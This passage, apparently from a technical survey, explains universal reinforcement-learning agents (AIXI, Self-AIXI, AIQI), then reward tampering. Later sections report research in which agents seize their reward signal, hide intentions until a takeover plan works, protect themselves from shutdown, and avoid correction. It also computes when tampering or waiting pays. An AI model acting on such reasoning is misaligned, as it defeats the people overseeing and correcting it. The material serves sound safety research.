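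Turner's criterion concerns how a system decides, so two systems that it places at opposite ends can behave identically. Suppose a Q-learner trains on many separate rounds of three pulls, with world G in a third of the rounds, and uses the history of the round as its state. If it tries everything often enough, its values for the first pull converge to 5/3 for the risky lever and 3/2 for the safe one, the same values AIXI calculates when it considers only G and H. The Q-learner then explores exactly as AIXI does, without any search. Their behavior differs if someone tells both agents that only a fifth of future rounds will be in G. AIXI recalculates and starts with the safe lever, while the Q-learner needs many more rounds to unlearn its preference for the risky one.

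Neural networks are harder to classify, because a network trained by REINFORCE may learn to plan internally. The update strengthens whatever computation produced a rewarded action. If that computation predicted and compared the outcomes of several actions, training makes such planning more likely in future. Reward association would then have produced a consequentialist agent, and the outcomes that agent preferred might or might not be related to reward.

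We therefore can't infer how a network makes decisions from the algorithm that trained it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that the field struggles to define even "model-based" and "model-free" agents precisely. They attribute this to the field's habit of modelling environments in detail while leaving the agent largely undefined, and they warn against treating Q-learning as a general model of an agent.

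The test with the light still applies to a network whose inner workings nobody understands. An experimenter can tell the network that a lever is empty and see whether it switches levers before its next pull. An immediate switch is good evidence of planning only if the network has not already learned, in similar cases, to switch levers after such a message.

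## Universal agents that predict their own returns

AIXI values an action by planning all its later actions in its model of the world. A Q-learner does not plan or use a model, but the classic proof that it finds the correct values covers only worlds with finitely many states. Previously, all the established optimal agents for general environments learned an explicit world model, and finding one that didn't was a well-known open problem. Of two newer agents, Self-AIXI keeps the world model but does not plan its later actions, and AIQI does not plan or use a world model.

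### Self-AIXI

AIXI makes a complete plan at every step, then plans from scratch after the next percept. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) call this wasteful in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Programs such as AlphaZero save some of the work by training a network to predict the moves that their search will choose. Self-AIXI is an idealised version of that idea. In addition to the mixture ξ over environments, it uses a mixture ζ over policies to predict its own actions. It updates ζ by Bayes' rule after each action, and ξ after each percept.

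The decision rule is

aₜ = arg maxₐ Q(h, a; ξ, ζ),

where Q(h, a; ξ, ζ) is the expected return in ξ if the agent takes action a now and afterwards acts as ζ predicts. AIXI's Q assumes that all later actions will be the best available.

The difference matters in the two-lever world with three pulls left and a weight of 1/3 on world G, because Self-AIXI values information only if it expects to use it. If ζ predicts that the agent will choose its last two levers by tossing a coin, each of those pulls has an expected reward of 5/12, averaged over both worlds, whichever lever the agent pulls first. The safe lever then has a value of 1/2 + 5/6 = 4/3 and the risky lever 1/3 + 5/6 = 7/6, so Self-AIXI pulls the safe one. If ζ instead predicts that the agent will make good use of what it learns, the values are the same as AIXI's, 3/2 for the safe lever and 5/3 for the risky one, and Self-AIXI pulls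 the risky lever.

Self-AIXI can improve because the best action is always at least as good as the average of the actions ζ predicts. Once the agent takes the best action, that action becomes part of the history, and ζ learns to predict it. The agent then chooses its next action using a better forecast of its own behaviour.

### When the agent does not trust itself

The original proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI makes two assumptions. The first is that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which depends on ζ. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a class of policies that meets this assumption, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) supplies one using reflective oracles, which let programs predict others as powerful as themselves. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions of its own actions become accurate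 along the histories it produces, and changing only the next action soon brings almost no improvement.

But the agent's behaviour might still be far from the best plan, since a plan may need several unusual actions in a row. The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", addresses this by limiting how far the agent falls short of the optimal value after any action. On average, the largest shortfall after any action may be at most c times the shortfall after the agent's own action, where c is less than 1/γ. With a discount of 0.9, the largest shortfall must therefore average less than about 11 percent above the agent's own, even if it follows an action the agent never takes.

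Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion". His example is an agent on an island that wants to reach another one. It swims very well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model assigns a 60 percent chance to sinking, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so the agent stays and never finds out that it would have swum. The assumption rules out this case by requiring, in effect, that the agent already know what it would do in the water.

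AIXI would jump, because its plan includes swimming. Wyeth sees a trade-off, since an agent that plans this way assumes nothing will interfere with its later actions. His post also offers a replacement theorem, based on an agent that starts out trusting itself, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that their assumption holds except in some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues later constructed a counterexample in which a pessimistic self-model traps Self-AIXI, and showed that planning a fixed number of steps ahead does not always free it. Self-AIXI as originally defined is therefore not guaranteed to match AIXI in general. A modified version does have a long-run performance guarantee, based on a proof that Yegon Kim and Juho Lee first developed for AIQI.

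### How AIQI works

Kim and Lee define AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI applies Bayes' rule to hypotheses about its own returns. It does not predict observations or simulate any future, and it has no separate model of its own actions.

The quantity it predicts is the return over the next H steps,

R = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·rₜ₊ₕ₋₁),

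where the factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. AIQI rounds this down to a multiple of 1/M, so that there are only M possible values. In the two-lever world, let H be 2, γ be 0.5 and M be 8. Two safe pulls then have a return of 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, and two risky pulls in world G have a return of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

To learn from past returns, AIQI writes them into its history directly after the corresponding actions. It can't do this at every step, because the return from the latest action depends on rewards that haven't arrived yet, so it inserts a return only once every N steps, where N is at least H. Here is the history before the seventh pull in world G, with N equal to 2.

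| Step | Action | Inserted return | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Safe | | 0.5 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Safe | | 0.5 |
| 5 | Risky | 0.75 | 1 |
| 6 | Risky | | 1 |
| 7 | Safe or risky | To be predicted | |

The return at step 5 covers steps 5 and 6, so the agent knows it in time for step 7. At step 8, the agent uses a second predictor, which has the returns for steps 2, 4 and 6. In general, it needs N predictors and uses them in rotation.

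Each predictor is a mixture of many hypotheses about returns, and Bayes' rule updates the hypotheses' weights whenever a return becomes known. The agent then predicts the next return for each possible action. Suppose it gives the risky lever a 90 percent chance of a return of 0.75 and a 10 percent chance of 0.625. The lever's estimated value is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.625, or about 0.74.

In world G, the return is 0.75 if the agent pulls the risky lever again at step 8 and 0.625 if it goes back to the safe one. AIQI's prediction of the return therefore combines what the lever does with what the agent will do next, without ever separating them.

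Finally, with probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest estimated value, and otherwise it picks an action at random. With two levers and τ at 0.01, the agent pulls the lever it considers worse once every 200 steps on average.

### Why looking one step ahead can be enough

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*. With probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best value obtainable from its current position, and suitable settings can make ε as small as desired. AIXI has no such guarantee for small ε, since no deterministic policy does.

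The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that the hypotheses must include the true probabilities of AIQI's returns, given how AIQI itself behaves. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's predictions, so the condition is self-referential, but reflective oracles can satisfy it. The theorem also limits the settings. The limits for a discount of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1 are as follows.

| Setting | Requirement |
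|---|---|
| Exploration rate τ | At most 0.001 |
| Number of return values M | At least 1,000 |
| Return horizon H | 66 steps |
| Period between inserted returns N | At least 104 steps |

The proof shows why the agent does not have to plan. Suppose some plan were much better than the agent's behaviour. Then at some point along that plan, taking the plan's action once and afterwards behaving as usual would raise the return. An agent with accurate predictions of its own returns would see this and take that action. So no plan can help if the agent cannot raise its return by changing a single action. Because of discounting, only a limited number of steps matter.

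The predictions must be accurate along the whole plan, including parts the agent rarely visits. Random exploration ensures this by giving every short sequence of actions some chance of occurring. It would also help the swimmer, who would sometimes jump in by chance, usually swim, and learn to expect to swim after jumping in. Kim and Lee use the same argument to show that Self-AIXI with random exploration is asymptotically ε-optimal. Self-AIXI's own policy must still be in ζ's class, but the proof does not need the "sensible off-policy" assumption.

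Asymptotic optimality therefore requires neither planning nor an explicit world model. However, the proof gives no useful estimate of how long the learning takes. With two actions and the settings above, it relies on the probability of particular sequences of 39 actions, and its lower bound on that probability is below 10⁻¹²⁸.

AIQI is also *asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal*, meaning that its value in any mixture ξ over the same class of environments eventually comes within ε of AIXI's. It can still act very differently from AIXI early on. In the trap world T, where one pull of the risky lever ends all reward, AIXI with a weight of 1/3 on G never pulls that lever. AIQI with τ = 0.01 has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding it for 1,000 pulls. Because no action earns reward after that pull, AIQI still counts as asymptotically optimal, as Thompson sampling does.

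### Learning from someone else's behaviour

The guarantees above concern histories that AIQI itself produces. By Hutter's self-optimising theorem, AIXI can also learn to act optimally from a history that another policy produced, if any policy can. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to do this, even approximately, if its hypotheses include all computable Markov models with a variable memory length. For any horizon of at least two steps, a small enough ε and a large enough M, they construct an environment, a discount and a previous policy for which it fails.

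With a horizon of two, the counterexample is a task played in rounds of two pulls, with a reward only at the end of each round. Pulling the left lever twice gives 1, left and then right gives 0, and any round that starts with the right lever gives 0.3. The previous player starts with either lever equally often, but after starting left pulls left again only 15 percent of the time. Starting left has therefore brought an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0.3 for starting right.

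AIQI learns these averages correctly and prefers to start with the right lever. AIXI, if its model has learned the rules of the game, predicts that pulling left twice gives 1 and does so. AIQI mistakenly treats the previous player's second pull as a forecast of its own. If AIQI took over and kept playing, it would occasionally start with left and learn that it follows up well, and the optimality theorem would then apply. But the record of another player's mistakes is less useful to AIQI than to an agent that models the game.

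### Experiments with small approximations

Both papers test computable agents that replace the universal mixtures with context tree weighting, which efficiently averages the predictions of many models with short memories. The baseline is MC-AIXI, an earlier approximation of AIXI that samples possible futures by tree search.

MC-AIXI chooses later actions at random in its simulations. Catt and colleagues changed only this part, so that their version draws those actions from a learned model of its own behaviour. Each program ran once on each task for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision. These are the average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps.

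| Task | MC-AIXI | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction made a clear difference in the first three tasks, but one run per task is weak evidence. The modified program also still uses tree search, so the experiment shows that a self-model can help a planner, but not whether it can replace one.

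AIQI's approximation does no search. Kim and Lee ran it eight times on each of the last three tasks in the table, with return horizons of 4 steps for rock-paper-scissors, 2 for poker and 12 for the grid. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI, because AIQI's approximation needs much less time per decision. For the same running time, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI in all three tasks. Kim and Lee plot reward over time but don't give final scores.

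This comparison favours AIQI somewhat, because MC-AIXI ran for fewer steps than in its original tests and, on the grid, used only 40 simulations per decision. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI can reach optimal performance with far more computation. Their AIQI program had only 9 or 13 possible return values and a period N equal to H, so it did not meet the conditions of the optimality theorem. *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, by the independent developer Noah (2026), reports that another implementation of AIQI runs 5 to 10 times as fast as the same library's MC-AIXI. This supports the claim about speed but not the one about reward.

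### Whether a capable agent needs a world model

A theorem from 2025 seems to contradict AIQI. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They consider an agent that receives goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for every goal. They prove that an observer can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

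√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for a transition of probability P. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for sequences of 51 subgoals and 0.05 for sequences of 201.

The observer gives the agent goals that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent picks the way more likely to succeed, so its choices over many such goals reveal the probabilities. In a test world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

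Richens and colleagues' theorem is compatible with AIQI's because AIQI pursues a single fixed reward. AIQI's choices only have to reveal which action is best for that reward, and this may reveal little about the rest of the world. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. It assumes a finite world that the agent fully observes, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond that case and requires competence at fewer kinds of goals.

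One could turn AIQI into a more general agent by giving it a different goal in its observations each day and rewarding it for achieving that goal. If it became good at achieving all of them, its choices would presumably encode a world model too, even though no part of its algorithm is a world model.

### An agent between planning and reward association

Like a Q-learner, AIQI estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest value, but it updates those estimates differently. Suppose a lever alternates between rewards of 1 and 0, and the agent looks only one step ahead. After a reward of 0, a Q-learner that stores one value per lever lowers that value. AIQI, once it has recognised the pattern, raises its estimate because the next reward will be 1. Meulemans and colleagues criticise ordinary model-free learning as retrospective because it fits the policy to past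 data even when the future will be different. AIQI is also model-free, but it can predict a change in its returns before the change happens.

AIQI could also pass the test in which a light comes on when the risky lever is empty. If similar lights on other machines have preceded low returns, the hypotheses that link such lights to low returns have gained weight, and AIQI can switch levers without first making an unrewarded pull.

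AIXI still learns things that AIQI does not. In the latent-learning maze, AIXI would learn the layout before any food appeared. AIQI would see only returns of 0, so hypotheses that disagree only about later returns would keep their relative weights. AIQI does keep the observations in its history, and some of its hypotheses may use them later. If someone replaced the reward with a new utility function, AIXI could apply its existing beliefs about the world to the new goal, while AIQI's hypotheses would still predict the old returns.

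The two agents also explore differently. AIXI tries the risky lever when it can plan to make good use of the result. An AIQI that starts with a higher estimate for the safe lever tries the risky one only by chance, and it keeps making random pulls long after learning which lever is better.

| Agent | What it predicts | How it values an action |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | By planning the best later actions |
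| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | By assuming that it will act as predicted |
| AIQI | Its own returns | By averaging the predicted returns |
| Simple Q-learner | No explicit hypotheses | By looking up a stored number |

AIQI chooses by comparing predicted outcomes, so it meets the definition of a consequentialist agent, but only in a narrow sense, because all it predicts about an outcome is how much reward it will bring. If two actions lead to very different worlds but have the same expected return, AIQI's predictions don't distinguish them. AIXI would also be indifferent between the two actions, but its model would predict how the resulting percepts differ.

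## What a reward maximiser does when it can control its reward

AIXI is indifferent between two futures that contain the same rewards. It therefore has no reason to prefer getting a reward by doing the intended task to getting the same reward by interfering with whatever delivers it. The designers' strong preference for the intended task affects AIXI's choice only if it affects AIXI's percepts.

AIXI's environment includes the source of its reward. If a person watches a robot and types in a score, the person, the keyboard and the cable are all part of that environment. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that AIXI's list of computable hypotheses includes the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. They expect this hypothesis to gain most of the weight, because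 it is true. AIXI would then carry out any available plan for taking over the key and keeping its reward at the maximum.

A simpler learner might never discover that it can control its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts an agent that understands the computer it runs on with one that only associates reward with completed tasks. The first agent could notice that every past success also put a high number into a particular memory location.

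Researchers call such interference *reward tampering*, or *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed levers to send current through wires in their brains. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the rats preferred this stimulation to food, to the point of starvation.

### When control is worth its cost

Suppose a task gives the agent a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent can instead spend two unrewarded steps gaining control of the reward signal, and then receive 1 per step.

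| Steps left | Return from the task | Return from taking control |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 98 |

With m steps left, controlling the reward yields a total of m − 2 and doing the task yields m/2, so control yields more when more than four steps remain. With a constant discount factor γ, control yields more if γ² is greater than 0.5, or γ is above about 0.71.

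The attempt may also fail. If people respond to failure by switching the agent off, and it receives no further reward, an agent with ten steps left needs a success rate above 62.5 percent for the attempt to increase its expected reward. The required rate falls towards 50 percent for very long horizons.

An agent may do best by waiting. Suppose it has 20 steps left, and an attempt to tamper with its reward would succeed with probability 0.6 now but 0.9 after five more steps. Trying now has an expected return of 10.8, and never trying returns 10. Working for five steps and then trying has an expected return of 14.2. During those five steps, the agent behaves exactly like one that will never tamper. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent that reasons the same way on a larger scale, hiding its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking over.

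### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modelled the opportunity to tamper as a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends the box a program, which the box applies to the incoming observation before the agent receives it. They compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

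The reward seeker programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P·r + (1 − P), which allows for full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). For a task with an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

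The goal seeker receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the utility. If three fake observations are enough and actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, using the box is better when P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. The prediction seeker, which receives utility for each correct prediction, uses the box to produce an easily predicted sequence. It makes fewer mistakes learning that it has a box than it would learning every detail of a complicated world.

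Only the knowledge seeker avoids constant use of the box. It values observations that rule out hypotheses, and it learns nothing about the outside world from the output of a program it wrote itself. The argument covers only a version that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists, which AIXI doesn't do under every prior.

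The agents lose nothing by using the box unless the environment can change their code. In a simplified case that Ring and Orseau analyse, the environment can replace the reward seeker with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still watch for threats because it needs to fake only the reward, not the rest of each observation. The goal and prediction seekers have to replace what they see, so they can't see threats.

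### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

The delusion box is available to the agent from the start. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to control its reward even if it wasn't given one. Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

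In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well. On the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, while on the *proximal* model it equals the number the camera reads. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model, and the agent would then try to control what the camera reads.

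The argument makes six assumptions about the agent and its situation:

1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would secure lasting control of its reward.
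6. It can defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

AIXI satisfies the first two almost by definition, because it considers every computable hypothesis and its plans account for what it would learn. Other agents might not, and Cohen accepts that a system can do a narrow task well without reasoning about where its reward comes from. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst forecast among its most plausible models, to discourage radically new actions.

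**The bias towards the distal model.** The two models predict the same percepts until the agent makes them disagree, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights before then. Whether the agent tests them therefore depends on their starting weights and the horizon. In the example above, suppose a test takes one step and forfeits that step's 0.5. With more than five steps left, the test raises the expected return if the proximal model's weight is above 1/(m − 5), which is 1/5 with ten steps left and 1/1,000 with 1,005. If the proximal model's program is ten bits longer than the distal one's, a horizon of a little over 1,000 steps is enough to justify the test. If it is 1,000 bits longer, no realistic horizon is long enough.

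Cohen expects the assumption to fail for a chess program. For an agent that only moves pieces, "winning gives reward" is a far simpler model than the proximal one, which includes a planet, a computer and a signal that someone could intercept. An agent that works in the wider world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little to that model's length.

Putting false numbers in front of the camera and pressing a button to mark them as invalid may not teach the agent the difference, because a slightly longer proximal model would still fit. In that model, reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thinks enough complications like this might make the proximal model too long for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to investigate.

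The choice of universal prior can also keep AIXI from running the test. Under one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, AIXI could believe that touching the camera ends all reward, so it would never touch the camera and find out otherwise. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every version of AIXI, though designers couldn't rely on getting such a prior by accident.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on its risk and on how many steps the agent has left. Suppose the two models have equal weight and the agent has ten steps left. A safe test raises its expected return from 5 to 5.75. If the test carries a 20 percent chance that people switch the agent off, the expected return falls to 4.6, and the agent leaves the camera alone. With 100 steps left, the same risky test is worthwhile because it raises the expected return from 50 to 58.6. Cohen adds that a very capable agent could probably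 find a safer experiment.

An agent with a short horizon gives up a larger share of its total reward to run any test. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use a short horizon in BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), a variant of AIXI that maximises reward only within the current episode. It runs in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time BoMAI can affect the outside world, it has already received all the rewards it is trying to maximise, so outside power is of no use to it. Under a formal assumption about its prior, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually learns this. They also prove that it comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who helps it explore. It could still deceive the operator inside the room. Cohen also warns that a time limit can fail, because an agent that can stop the clock may gain a longer episode.

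Once the agent receives 1 at every step, it can improve its expected return only by making a loss of control less likely. If the chance of losing control is 1 in 1,000 at each step, an agent with no discount and no fixed end can expect 1,000 rewards. Reducing the chance to 1 in 10,000 raises this to 10,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same reduction adds less than 1 percent, but no other use of the agent's resources would add anything. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* concludes that such an agent would compete with humanity for all usable energy, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera a little better.

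The interviewers asked why the agent would not simply overwrite the reward in its own memory, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would still have to secure the computer. He also thinks that an agent too weak to prevent a shutdown would have little reason to try overwriting its reward.

Hutter's earlier view rests on a similar point about survival. In 2003 he expected that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. But he thought AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward directly, because doing so was unlikely to help it survive, just as he thought most people avoid hard drugs because of their long-term effects. In 2012 he still answered "likely no" to whether AIXI would hack its reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. He repeated this answer in *Can Intelligence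 Explode?* (2012), which describes most such questions about AIXI as open.

This objection is sound if tampering shortens the agent's life. If an agent with ten steps left takes control and then survives only four more, it receives a total reward of 4, less than the 5 it would get from the task. But drugs also damage the user's judgement, whereas Ring and Orseau point out that their reward seeker can still reason and observe the world. Concern for survival gives such an agent a reason to protect itself before or after it tampers, and a reason to abstain from tampering only if protection is impossible or would mean giving up too much reward. Hutter later co-authored the 2022 argument, in which the agent does protect itself.

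The survival argument also depends on the scale of the rewards, because death counts as zero reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that rescaling rewards can turn AIXI from suicidal to self-preserving. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the ten-step example gives returns of −2 for control, −5 for the task and 0 for immediate death, so control is still better than the task, but death is now better than both.

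**Defeating opponents.** People might use other AI systems to guard against a tampering agent. Cohen replies that if the guards are also reward maximisers, the agent can offer to secure maximum reward for them too, and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply doesn't apply to guards with other goals. AIXI's decision rule also doesn't determine whether a takeover is physically possible. The assumptions about lasting control and defeating opponents are claims about the world, and they are less secure than the argument's account of what AIXI would try to do.

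### Judging the future by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked for agent designs with no incentive to tamper with reward, however capable the agent. They used *causal influence diagrams*, which draw actions, rewards and other variables as nodes and causal effects as arrows. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions through that variable to a reward. Even then, whether it has the incentive depends on the probabilities and reward values.

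In an ordinary reward maximiser's diagram, one path runs from an action to the state of the world and then to reward. Another runs from the action to the program that computes reward, and from there to reward. *Current-reward-function optimisation*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for self-modifying agents, removes the second path. At step k, the agent no longer maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), but instead maximises Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

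where Sₜ is the state at a future step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. The agent still predicts the consequences of changing the function, but it scores them with the function it has now.

In the ten-step example, suppose taking control means rewriting the reward function so that it always gives 1. The current function gives 0.5 for each step of work and 0 otherwise. Judged by the current function, an agent that takes control and stops working gets 0, rather than the 8 it would get from the rewritten one. If it goes back to work after taking control, it gets 4, because taking control uses two steps. Doing the task from the start gives 5, and under the current function tampering scores lower than working at every other horizon too.

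The agent may still care about its future reward function, because that function will guide its later actions. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial function rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes its settings.

| Agent | What it does | What it collects |
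|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Changes the settings to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings | Diamonds |
| Treats the user's input as evidence about the intended function | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

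The second agent resists correction because a future self that collects diamonds would achieve nothing of value by its current standard. The third plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the correction, but it also won't protect a good function from accidents.

These results require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, for example, an agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The agent that plans for changes may also alter its reward function if the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

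The agent that learns the intended function has a different weakness. It never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's input relates to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship, and a mistake could lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction. The agent might also interrogate the user by force to learn more.

### When the goal is a utility function over observations

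Replacing AIXI's reward with a fixed utility function over histories leaves the agent no reward signal to seize, but it can still tamper with its observations. If the utility function counts the diamonds that appear on camera, a picture of a diamond scores as high as a real one. Using the current utility function to score future outcomes doesn't prevent this, because that function already gives the picture a high score.

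*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of the grid with this problem. The agent sees only four nearby tiles and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The pictures make it harder for the agent to find its way if it navigates with the same camera, but not if the reward function has its own camera.

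In principle, a utility function over the full history can solve this. It takes the agent's actions as input as well as its observations, so it can give zero to any history in which the agent went to fetch the pictures. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward only that policy. But a designer who could write down the policy would not need the agent to find it. A useful function has to recognise success however the agent achieves it and reject every way of faking it.

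Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens should still believe the goal area is empty, and so gain nothing from the picture. For this to work, the observations must sometimes reveal real progress, and the scoring function must evaluate the beliefs correctly. If it doesn't, the agent could aim for beliefs that are wrongly given high scores.

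The beliefs of an agent like AIXI are especially hard to interpret because they are weights on programs, and a program can predict percepts accurately without containing anything people would recognise as a diamond. Cohen and colleagues treat BoMAI's world model as a black box for this reason. The knowledge seeker shows that an agent with a goal defined over observations need not delude itself, but it gathers information instead of doing a task someone has chosen. It remains uncertain whether designers could write a utility function for collecting diamonds that resists fakes equally well.

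## Whether agents trained with reward come to seek it

A reward maximiser has reason to take over its reward signal, but a trained neural network has that reason only if training has made it a reward maximiser. Training with reward changes a network so that it collects more reward, though the network could still be aiming at something else that usually brings reward.

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target" of systems trained with reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. AIXI clearly meets this definition. It is harder to tell whether a trained network does, because reward and task completion nearly always occur together in training.

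### Turner's argument

The argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which make rewarded actions more likely. It has three main premises:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded action.
2. Those computations need not represent reward.
3. Training that selects for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot's network was using to recognise rubbish and guide its arm, so the robot becomes more likely to pick up rubbish in similar situations. The reward changes the network's weights, but the network may never observe it, whereas AIXI observes its reward at every step.

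The robot might later learn what the button does, but Turner doubts that it would then press the button itself, because training has never strengthened a decision the robot made in order to get the button pressed. Similarly, if all the rubbish had been in a blue room, nobody would expect the robot to start pursuing blue walls as a goal. Turner allows that a network may become a reward optimiser if it already acts because it expects reward, since each reward then strengthens that way of deciding. The second premise is therefore a claim about what a network is likely to be computing early in training.

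The third premise answers the common objection that training must produce reward optimisers because it keeps whatever earns the most reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object in its world. Networks that seek reward, the goal or red objects then all earn the same return, so selecting for return doesn't favour any of them. Turner adds that evolution selected people for the number of their descendants without making that number their aim.

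*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case of this kind, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. Brown and Young studied over 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise. These results support the third premise, though the goals were features of a small world, and reward itself was hardly a candidate for what the agents would learn to seek.

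Turner also discusses the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, such as Watkins and Dayan's for Q-learning. Under their conditions, a huge reward on the other side of the world raises the value of every step towards it, so a learner would end up crossing the world for cocaine if taking it gave that reward. But the theorems require the learner to try everything, which an agent in the real world can't do safely. They therefore don't show that a practical learner will discover that it can control its reward, or that it will come to want that control.

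An agent that understands its own training might even avoid the button. If it wants rubbish in bins, it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and that less rubbish would then end up in bins. An agent that reasons this way is judging the future by its current reward function. Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with helping form the argument, points out that such an agent might still seize the button to stop anyone else from changing its goals. An agent that doesn't seek reward can therefore still be dangerous to the people who train it.

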